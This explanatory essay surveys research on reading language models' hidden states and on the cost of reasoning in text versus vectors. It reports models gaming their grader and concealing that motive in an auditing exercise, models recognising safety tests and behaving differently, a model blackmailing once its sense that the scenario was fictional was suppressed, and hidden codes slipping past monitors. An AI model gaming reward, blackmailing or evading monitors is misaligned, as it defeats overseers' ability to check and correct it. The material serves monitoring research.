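A probe answers one question that a researcher chooses in advance. To find out whether a state encodes "this text is in French", a researcher collects states from French and other texts and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{French} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for the French ones and 0 for the rest, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Probes cost little to run, but each needs labelled examples and finds nothing its designer didn't think of. A probe can also succeed by picking up information that the model encodes and never uses.

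Activation oracles are language models that accept any plain-language question about another model's hidden states, also called activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to take these activations as part of their input and answer questions about them. The training mixes questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice at predicting the text around a given activation. In one test, a model had learned to play Taboo, hinting at the word "tree" without using it. The oracle named both the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

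An oracle might answer correctly without reading the model's thoughts. An activation contains a good deal of information about the text that produced it, so the oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. It is less of a problem for the Taboo result, because the secret word never appears in the conversation, although an oracle could still guess the word from the hints.

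The wording of a question can also bias an oracle's answer. A group at Anthropic trained some oracles with a simple method and found that rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, made up a story about memorable brand names. Such false answers are hard to spot because the question has already supplied a plausible subject.

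### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

That group's main project avoids the leading question by not asking one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One becomes a verbaliser, which receives a single activation $h$ in place of a token and writes a description $z$ of a few hundred tokens. The other becomes a reconstructor, which reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

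$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a model that had to continue from the rebuilt vector would be working from a lossy copy.

This reward doesn't require the description to make sense. In early runs, the verbaliser sometimes drifted into garbled text, like the "lamp lamp seven" code, while the reconstruction score rose. To fix this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and penalised large departures from that starting point. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction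 score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' meaning. The researchers expect that enough further training would probably bring the codes back.

The descriptions have led to discoveries that the researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, and in one case before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the researchers found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

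The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. After Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt a vector from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's state. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. One attempt ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not always produce a coherent new plan.

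### How often Claude registered a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing it down. To look for unwritten suspicions in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had another model grade the descriptions for signs that Claude took the task for an evaluation. They flagged the whole response if even one description showed such signs.

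In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software-repair tasks. It also flagged 16% of responses in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, though Claude never mentioned being tested there. It flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude wrote nothing about a test.

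These rates moved in the expected direction when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for "this is a test". They also tended to fall when Claude rewrote the prompts to look more natural, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone with a puzzling lab result. Together, these results are good evidence that the method detects something real. But the 26% figure doesn't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being tested. It depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, and a description such as "Consistent with swebench task format" could reflect a familiar layout more than a suspicion.

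The method also missed suspicions that Claude had written out. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder flagged fewer responses than simply reading Claude's text did. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

The J-lens provided evidence that awareness of this kind can affect behaviour. In a similar blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had "fake" and "fictional" in its J-space before it wrote anything, and it never blackmailed anyone. When the researchers suppressed those words and related ones, it sometimes did. The suppression could also have disturbed other things, but the result makes it hard to assume that the model would have behaved as well if it had taken the scenario to be real.

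### False and missing claims

The descriptions often contain false statements, and these did not become less frequent as reconstruction improved. One description of the carrot couplet quotes the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the prompt. The reconstructor can still rebuild much of the vector from that description, because it can use the rhyme, the animal and the playful tone and give little weight to the jacket.

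Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some ways to judge which of the verbaliser's claims are more likely to be true. General themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. They derived these rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The rules may not hold for claims about what the model is working out, which are the ones that matter for safety. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible thought that the activation does not contain.

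Omissions are harder to detect than falsehoods. Some information may be in a form that a model can't put into words. For instance, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, even when other tools can find it. What gets put into words also depends on which layer is read. For an auditing exercise, Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. An autoencoder reading a layer just below the middle produced descriptions that included the motive, while descriptions from one reading a layer two thirds of the way up included only particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

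Even with the better layer, an AI auditor that could use the autoencoder but not the training data found the hidden motive in only 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without an autoencoder.

The autoencoder uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it is far more suitable for routine monitoring, but it produces a list of words rather than sentences.

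### Reading models that reason in vectors

The models discussed so far write their long reasoning as text. Neuralese in the stricter sense needs separate tests, on models that pass vectors from one reasoning step to the next. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two such designs, Coconut and CODI. Both produce six vectors before answering, and each vector becomes the next input with no token in between. Both learn from written solutions, which the vectors gradually replace or imitate.

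Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, cutting the reasoning short or removing it entirely almost never changed the answer, so the models mostly did not need them. This weakens an earlier claim that Coconut solves such puzzles by searching many paths at once in its vectors. Interpreting unused vectors would reveal little about how a model gets its answers, so the rest of the study uses arithmetic word problems, where the models did need the vectors.

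In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the task is to find her total time. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each vector, kept the ten highest-ranked tokens, and searched them for the numbers of a known solution in an order that would work. For Carmen's problem, they found 30, 40 and 70 in that order. They counted a solution as recovered only if they found every step, but they ignored the plus and times signs, which the vectors rarely encode.

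| Model | Size | Correct answers with a full solution recovered | Same, without borrowing numbers from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 Small | 124 million parameters | 93% | 65% |
| Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B, CODI on either base | 124 million to 1 billion | 65–71% | 8–17% |

The search found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8% of the time, so a generous search alone does not explain the high figures. The gap between the two columns shows that most of these models store results such as 30 and 40 but not the numbers used to calculate them.

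A monitor usually has no known solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover solutions from the vectors alone. They guessed which sum each vector held, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the vector's leading number changed accordingly. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, this confirmed a full solution in 93% of correct answers if at least one of three edits per step had to work, and in 67% if all three did. The method succeeded much less often on wrong answers, the ones a monitor would most want explained.

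Experiments that overwrite the vectors support the same conclusion. Suppose a team of 3 recruits 5 people and each member then recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. A CODI model with 1 billion parameters stores the 8 in the third of its six vectors and the 16 in the fifth. On problems of this type, replacing those vectors with averages from other problems with the same intermediate results left accuracy unchanged. Using averages from problems with different results lowered accuracy, and sometimes the model gave the answer that follows from the substituted number. Most of the other tokens the lens showed had low probability and no clear meaning. Replacing the last two vectors with random ones did not reduce accuracy.

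### A larger model that revises a whole page

DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, is a harder case because it does general work, not just short sums. It starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* whether those vectors contain anything that tokens could not express.

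The design makes this question easier to answer because each vector is an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, it passes on 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog". When Engels and colleagues reduced these mixtures so that only tokens with a probability above 3% still carried specific information, performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks stayed the same. In 800 everyday conversations, even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the remaining tokens were the word that ended up at that position or a nearby one, or a similar word.

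How much hidden reasoning one attributes to the model depends on whether its vectors count as readable. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computation that passes through no readable step. DiffusionGemma's is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on if nobody can read the vectors, but 1.1 times if they count as readable.

Readable snapshots don't necessarily explain how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text doesn't contain the digit the later numbers depended on. In another case the model gave a wrong count of square numbers, filled in the reasoning below it, and then went back to correct the count. In the final text, the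 correct count appears before the reasoning, even though the model wrote it afterwards.

In tests, a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's finished text as from Gemma 4's. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers one canvas after another, so anything it carries from one canvas to the next is already text.

### Whether the tools will keep up

The optimistic case rests on the finding that the vectors people have examined most closely often contain familiar words and numbers, and that editing them changes the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a verbaliser is rewarded for reporting everything in an activation, so its reports might be honest even when the model it describes is deceptive. If that held up, a developer who lost the written chain of thought would still have something to read.

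Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is less willing to rely on decoding hidden states. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), it warns that designs with opaque recurrence could quickly make models much harder to monitor. It asks developers to disclose such designs and to test monitors against models they have fine-tuned to evade them. The measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which first appeared on Redwood's blog, counts written tokens as readable and hidden states as unreadable. Under that rule, the fact that a vector can be decoded today is no reason to treat it as text, and the decoder's reliability has to be shown separately.

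The caution seems justified for now, because the tests of these tools have been fairly easy. The Haiku model in the auditing exercise had learned to conceal its motive in its writing, which is different from learning to make its activations unreadable. A decoder that works on such a model could still fail on one whose training rewarded evading the decoder.

The evidence is mixed on whether the tools weaken as models grow. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 Small to the larger Llama cut the share of confirmed solutions by as much as 49 percentage points, while CODI's share changed by 8 points at most. The J-lens swaps worked better on Sonnet and Opus than on the smaller Haiku. Of the autoencoders for the three Claude models tested, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction score but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information.

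How a model learned to use its vectors may affect their readability more than its size does. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and DiffusionGemma's vectors are mixtures of tokens by design. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say their methods may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors from the start, with less written reasoning to imitate. Engels and colleagues give a similar warning about different architectures and heavy training that rewards only the final result.

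## What it costs to write every step of reasoning as text

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens picks one at each step, so each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits of information. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, almost 4,000 times as much. *AI 2027* makes a version of this calculation, quoted in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, and notes that a token holds about as much information as one of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state.

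The calculation compares only how much information the vector and the text can hold. Writing would be a terrible way to think if later steps needed most of those 65,536 bits, but what a model loses by writing depends on how much of the vector those steps need and whether they can get it another way.

### What the gap in bits leaves out

A hidden state's capacity is only an upper limit on the information the model uses, since two states can differ slightly in every number and still lead to the same output. When Engels and colleagues reduced DiffusionGemma's vectors to the tokens with a probability above 3%, its benchmark scores stayed the same.

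An ordinary model's hidden states follow from its weights and the text so far, which is why software can delete the key-value cache and compute it again. In that sense, the model loses no information when it writes, but it does lose work it has already done. Suppose that by layer 60 it has concluded that a witness in a story is lying, and the next token it writes is "The". The bottom layers of the next pass receive "The" and nothing about the witness. According to *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the model must either use tokens to describe its intermediate state or work it out again at every position.

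The cache reduces this loss, because the upper layers of later passes can read the conclusion about the witness. Wang and colleagues call such results "depth-frozen". Most layers of a deep network can build on a result from layer 10, but almost none can build on one from near the top, and the top layer's output never enters the cache.

A model can also write out more of its intermediate results. For example, to follow a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps, it must work out each position from the one before. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) notes that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve tasks whose number of sequential steps grows with the input. A model that writes down the current cup after each swap can follow the ball. Each note needs only $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, so one token per swap is enough, whereas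 copying out a full hidden state would take about 3,950 tokens.

Searching for a route through a network of connected points is harder in writing, because a written search follows one path at a time, while a vector could in principle hold every point reached so far. The same paper cites a theoretical result that a two-layer transformer with such vectors needs only as many steps as the network's diameter, the greatest distance between any two points. Following a single path takes quadratically more steps. Writing out the reasoning should therefore add little work when an intermediate result is short, and the most when the model has to keep track of many candidates.

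Rounding a vector to a word may even help, because choosing a token wipes out any error too small to change the choice. Without rounding, if each step of a vector computation enlarges existing errors by 5%, an error grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. *13 Arguments* adds that early layers can specialise in tasks such as handling syntax if they don't also have to deal with everything left over from the previous pass. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), committing to one token makes precise computation possible but risks an early misstep.

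None of this shows how large the loss is in practice. Measuring it requires a fair comparison between models that reason in vectors and models that reason in text.

### Replacing the words

The simplest way to avoid the bottleneck is to skip the token. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, replaced the embedded token at the bottom of the next pass with the last hidden state itself:

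$$h_{t+1}^{(0)} = h_t^{(L)} \quad \text{instead of} \quad h_{t+1}^{(0)} = E(x_{t+1}).$$

The model does this for a fixed number of steps, then returns to writing. It trains first on ordinary written solutions. In later stages, one or two vectors replace the first written step, then another one or two replace the second, until no written reasoning remains. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help the model predict that text but don't have to reproduce the deleted steps.

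Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, which was already small and old in 2024. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles they built. Each ProsQA puzzle lists made-up facts, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". The model has to find a chain of facts that links a named individual to the right category, among many chains that don't.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
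|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with a meaningless "pause" token for each vector | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted text | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but the versions without any vectors did nearly as well, so most of the gain must come from the training stages. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later found, similarly, that Coconut hardly needs its vectors on such puzzles. Hao and colleagues instead explained the gain as a search along several paths at once. When they made the model switch to words after one vector, it gave several next steps some probability, with 0.33 on the most likely one. After two vectors, it put 0.87 on a step that did not follow from that one, so the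 first vector had apparently not ruled out the alternatives.

The school mathematics results are better evidence about the vectors, because there the vectors added 10 points over pause tokens. Coconut still scored almost 9 points lower than written reasoning, though it used fewer steps, about 8 instead of 25.

Part of Coconut's trouble may be that a top hidden state is an odd thing to put at the bottom of a network that has only ever received words there. *Soft Thinking* (2025) avoids this, and needs no training, by feeding in a mixture of word vectors weighted by the model's own probabilities, much as DiffusionGemma does between rounds:

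$$h_{t+1}^{(0)} = \sum_i p_i\, E(i).$$

*Soft Thinking* reports higher accuracy and shorter output on mathematics and programming, and attributes this to exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They tested three reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The models averaged 72.1%, 80.1% and 79.2% with mixtures, compared with 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.0% with ordinary sampled text.

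They then looked at how one of the models responded to mixtures of words over nearly a million steps. Its next prediction was almost the same as if it had received only the most probable word, and usually had little in common with the prediction the second word would have produced. When they manually mixed 60% of one word with 40% of another, the logit lens showed continuations of both words in the first two or three layers, but the continuation of the 40% word then faded. A model that keeps following its most probable word is doing greedy decoding, which tends to produce repetitive text and rarely abandons a bad line of reasoning.

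The remedy was to add noise. For each word $i$, Wu and colleagues drew a random number $g_i$ from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution and used the weights

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log p_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

The smaller $\tau$ is, the closer the blend comes to a single sampled word. With $\tau = 0.5$, the averages rose to 79.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, between 0.4 and 1.1 points above sampled text. The researchers chose that value after trying several, which could explain part of such small gains. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) builds a reinforcement learning method on the same noise and still defends the parallel-paths explanation, but warns that reasoning can degrade or start repeating when the model receives unfamiliar mixtures. The extra information in a blend seems to help, but far less than the number of bits suggests, at least in models that learned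 to read one word at a time.

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method with a narrower channel than ordinary text, called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. It replaces written reasoning with up to 128 tokens drawn from a set of 64 new tokens that had no prior meaning. Each token carries at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, so a whole chain carries at most 768 bits, about as much as 46 ordinary tokens could.

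To give the new abstract tokens a use, the researchers first let the model see a written solution while it processed them, but kept it from using the solution directly when it produced the answer, so any useful information had to pass through the tokens. The model then practised producing the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewarded the token sequences that led to good responses.

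| Qwen3-8B | Written reasoning | Abstract tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 90.8%, 144 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens | 50.5%, 174 tokens |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 25.6%, 9,343 tokens | 24.4%, 3,438 tokens |

The token counts include the response. Shuffling the abstract tokens cut the MATH-500 score by about 8 points, roughly to where the model had started, so their order matters and they do more than give the model extra computation. Only 6 bits a step return to the bottom of the network, but the model can also use the hidden states at those positions, through the cache, when it writes the response. The result therefore doesn't show that 6 bits a step can carry everything the response needs.

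The AIME figures are less conclusive. If the limit of 128 abstract tokens applied there too, most of the 3,438 tokens were in the response, where the model could still write out its working. The written baseline was also modest, since Ramji and colleagues switched off the models' own "thinking mode". A related model with 14 billion parameters scores 70% on the same competition when it reasons at length in ordinary text. So a short private code can replace fairly short written reasoning with a small loss of accuracy, but Ramji and colleagues haven't shown that it can replace long written reasoning. In Schulz's terms, such a code is encoded reasoning rather than neuralese, because it consists of tokens but a person can't read it.

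### Keeping the words and adding vectors

Other designs let the model go on writing and give it more computation in vectors as well. One is recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. It has eight layers: two at the bottom ($P$), four in the middle that repeat ($R$), and two at the top ($C$). For an input $x$ and $r$ repetitions,

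$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 = \text{random}, \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The middle layers receive the input $e$ again on every repetition, which keeps their output tied to the question. With 32 repetitions, the model's eight layers perform as many layer computations as a model with $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training, so the user can choose it later.

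Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparison model that went through the middle layers only once. After each model had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10% of GSM8K problems and the comparison model solved 2%. When fully trained, the looped model solved 42% with 32 repetitions and 0% with one. It needed fewer repetitions on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, where eight were nearly enough to reach its best score. The model could also stop early when another repetition barely changed its prediction, and on average it used 3.5 more repetitions on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

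These scores come from prompts with worked examples, so the looped model was writing out steps too. The twin is also a weak baseline, because it did far less computation per token. The comparison shows that extra repetitions help a small network, but not that looping is a better use of computation than a larger ordinary network or more writing. The load "equivalent to 50 billion parameters" mentioned in the paper's summary refers to the amount of computation, not the level of performance. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters trained on five times as much text, scored 66% on the same mathematics test.

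The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of the argument about bits. It writes tokens as usual, but also sends the top hidden state back to the bottom:

$$h_{t+1}^{(0)} = W^H h_t^{(L)} \odot \sigma\big(W^G E(x_{t+1})\big).$$

The vector $h_t^{(L)}$ supplies the content, and the token's embedding controls how much of each number in it passes through. The function $\sigma$ turns each of the embedding's transformed numbers into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the content by these values, number by number. The matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$ are the only additions to the network, and they add less than 1% to the computation needed to produce a token.

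The models had 1 billion parameters and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. At 16 bits each that is 24,576 bits, nearly 1,500 times the capacity of a token. Since the vector is optional, Wang and colleagues could run the same trained model with and without it:

| Test | 400B tokens, vector off | 400B tokens, vector on | Ordinary model, 400B tokens | Ordinary model, 1,000B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
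| GSM8K | 68.1% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2% | 41.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

Switching the vector on improved every score by between 0.7 and 3.6 points, with almost no extra computation per token. On the mathematics tests, the model then outscored an ordinary one trained on two and a half times as much text, though its training used 1.5 times the usual computation per token. A version trained with 1.28 times the usual computation gained 3.1 points on GSM8K from the vector and lost 0.6 on MATH-500. These improvements are modest for a channel 1,500 times wider. The token and the cache were evidently already carrying most of what the model needed from one step to the next.

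A wider channel might also let a model write less. Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, switching the vector on often made solutions shorter. Wang and colleagues suspect the effect shrank after tuning because the example solutions came from models that write everything out, which taught this model to do the same. Later work is trying other connections. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), for instance, feeds back the outputs of individual parts of layers along with the final state.

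A third approach, *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), starts a problem in vectors and finishes it in text, on the theory that vectors suit exploration and words suit checking. A fixed matrix, computed from the model's own vocabulary tables, converts each top hidden state into something that resembles an input. The method also reads the hidden states with the logit lens, which doesn't affect the process. When the lens shows a token that normally ends a response, or when its probabilities become very spread out, the model switches to writing text. The cache from the vector phase stays in place, so the text can build on it.

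Li and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B, first without extra training and then with about 70,000 training examples. As a control, which many papers in this area lack, they also trained a text-only version on the same examples. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the percentages can easily be converted to problems solved.

| Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025 | Accuracy | Problems solved | Average tokens and vectors |
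|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.0% | 21 | 15,730 |
| Text only, trained on the new examples | 73.3% | 22 | 12,687 |
| LaTER without training | 73.3% | 22 | 10,661 |
| LaTER with training | 80.0% | 24 | 10,575 |

Trained LaTER solved only two more problems than the trained control on one benchmark, which is weak evidence by itself. But it also beat the control on the other six benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4.8 points, and used fewer steps on all seven, so the improvement is hard to attribute to chance or to the examples.

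The untrained version is less dependable. On two other models, accuracy fell in seven of 14 comparisons, including a drop from 97.6% to 93.6% on MATH-500 for a model with 32 billion parameters. The timing of the switch also matters. When Qwen3-14B took the same number of vector steps on every AIME problem, its accuracy peaked at only 63.3%, with around 50 to 60 steps, and was lower with longer vector phases.

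The vector phase is also very short, averaging 41 steps in the training examples, while a solution to an AIME problem takes more than 10,000 tokens. If the trained model behaves in use as it did in training, well over 99% of its steps are still text. LaTER is evidence that a brief start in vectors can make the text that follows shorter and better, but it offers little evidence on whether the model could do without the rest of the text.

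### What latent reasoning costs in turn

An ordinary transformer can train on all the tokens in a text in parallel, because the text is already there and each layer needs only the results of the layer below. Feeding the top layer's hidden state into the next position prevents this, because position 2 can't start until position 1 has gone through every layer. An exact version of the full-bandwidth transformer would need 8,192 sequential passes for each of the 8,192-token sequences it trained on. Coconut needs $n + 1$ sequential passes to train with $n$ vectors, which is manageable for six vectors but impractical for thousands.

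Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using an approximation. The first pass processes the page as usual. The second gives every position the hidden state that its left-hand neighbour had in the first pass, the third uses the states from the second, and so on. Each pass still processes all positions in parallel. After $k$ passes, a hidden state has influenced positions up to $k - 1$ places to its right. The states stop changing after about three passes, so this short reach seems to be enough even for a model that will write thousands of tokens, though nobody quite knows why the states settle so quickly.

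A model trained with one and two passes became unstable when the loop ran longer. Using three passes in 3% of the batches kept it stable through 30 passes, and stability was similar at 1,000 passes in a further test. Because three quarters of the training needed no feedback, the total computation was 1.28 to 1.5 times the usual amount. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, with more computation for each training token, the usual amount for each token the model writes, and some extra passes to read a prompt.

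The problem with recurrent depth is that each position goes through a much deeper network, although all positions can still train in parallel. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues sent the training signal back through only the last eight repetitions. Their first two large runs still failed, in ways that small trials had not shown. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens became identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state passed on from the previous repetition, so 32 repetitions did no better than one.

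Models learning to reason in vectors also lack examples to learn from. Coconut without its staged training did slightly worse on GSM8K than a model that answered immediately. Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500 after training to use abstract tokens with reinforcement learning alone, no better than before. Both methods needed written solutions to get started. Geiping and colleagues say recurrent depth has the advantage of avoiding this need, because the model loops between ordinary tokens and can learn to do so from ordinary text. The full-bandwidth transformer can also learn from ordinary text.

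Reinforcement learning is harder when reasoning passes through hidden states. It works by trying different chains of reasoning and making the successful ones more probable, which requires both variety and a probability for each chain. Sampling tokens provides both. Wu and colleagues point out that a hidden state passed straight on, as in Coconut, is the same every time, so there are no alternatives to try. They add noise, which restores the variety and has a formula for the probabilities. The full-bandwidth transformer still samples tokens, but the probability of each now depends on a hidden state that the text alone doesn't record. To calculate the probability of a chain that another version of the model wrote, developers would have to replay it token by token or approximate the replay with a few passes. Wang and colleagues checked that the approximation is close, but have not yet trained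 a model that way.

Looping also increases waiting time and memory use. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every additional loop is another full run through the shared layers, and standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop. Some of this is avoidable. Geiping and colleagues kept the keys and values of only four repetitions, overwriting the older ones, without lowering the score on a conversation test. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports speeding up the same model by 5.2 to 7.2 times with no loss of accuracy. Looping may also get the user an answer sooner if it saves the model from writing 1,000 tokens.

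### Whether developers will move to it

*13 Arguments* gives six reasons to expect a move to neuralese and seven to doubt it, but its author reaches no confident opinion. Some of the arguments look different in light of research from 2026.

The full-bandwidth transformer greatly weakens the objection about parallel training. It adds two matrices and can start from an ordinary, partly trained model. The post had argued that a successful neuralese model would probably need a drastically different architecture, because recurrence based on minimal changes to a transformer had failed. But the full-bandwidth transformer has only 1 billion parameters, and methods that work at that size often work less well at larger ones. Its developers expect the benefit to grow with depth, because the top state of a deeper network holds the results of more computation, but they have not tested this.

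However, the post expects recurrence to become more attractive as developers shift computation from imitating text to reinforcement learning. They once used about 100 times as much computation for imitation as for reinforcement learning, while xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 suggested equal amounts. Reinforcement learning already produces tokens one after another, so recurrence slows training less there. That seems right about speed, but the argument leaves out the problems with variety and probabilities, which are worst for designs without tokens.

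The post also raises an objection about training time that none of the new methods removes. Developers rarely train a model for longer than six months, since better hardware and methods would overtake it. Deeper computation makes each batch of text take longer, so fewer batches fit into the six months, and past a certain size, larger batches stop making up for the smaller number. A recurrent model has to learn enough extra from each batch to compensate. In the full-bandwidth results it did learn more per token, which is encouraging, but again only at a small scale.

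Readable reasoning also has commercial value because developers and customers use it to find out why a model misread an instruction and to catch misuse. One reader of the post added that readable reasoning may make models more capable if developers train them on reasoning that the models have reread and corrected. Even so, according to the post, companies probably would not keep readable reasoning for long if neuralese models were much more capable.

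The models published so far are not much more capable. Removing the written reasoning mostly saved tokens, with some loss of accuracy, and the more convincing gains came from designs that kept reasoning in text. Companies now run these models at such a large scale that they might still want a gain of two or three points, or a third fewer tokens.

One of the post's arguments against a move to neuralese is out of date. The argument is that no neuralese model works at scale, despite years of effort. But GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model already in public use, reportedly loops internally while still writing a chain of thought, so recurrence seems to have been added to text rather than replacing it.

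## What it costs to keep memories and messages in text

A model that reasons in text can also use the key-value cache of everything it has read and written so far. The cache no longer helps when a task exceeds the context window, the limit on how many tokens a model can take in at once, or when one model hands work to another. The model that continues the work then has only the text, and must reconstruct what it can of the earlier hidden states from it.

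AI agents, models that work through long tasks with tools such as a file system or a browser, run into both problems because they mostly keep their memories as text and send each other text.

### Replacing a context with a summary

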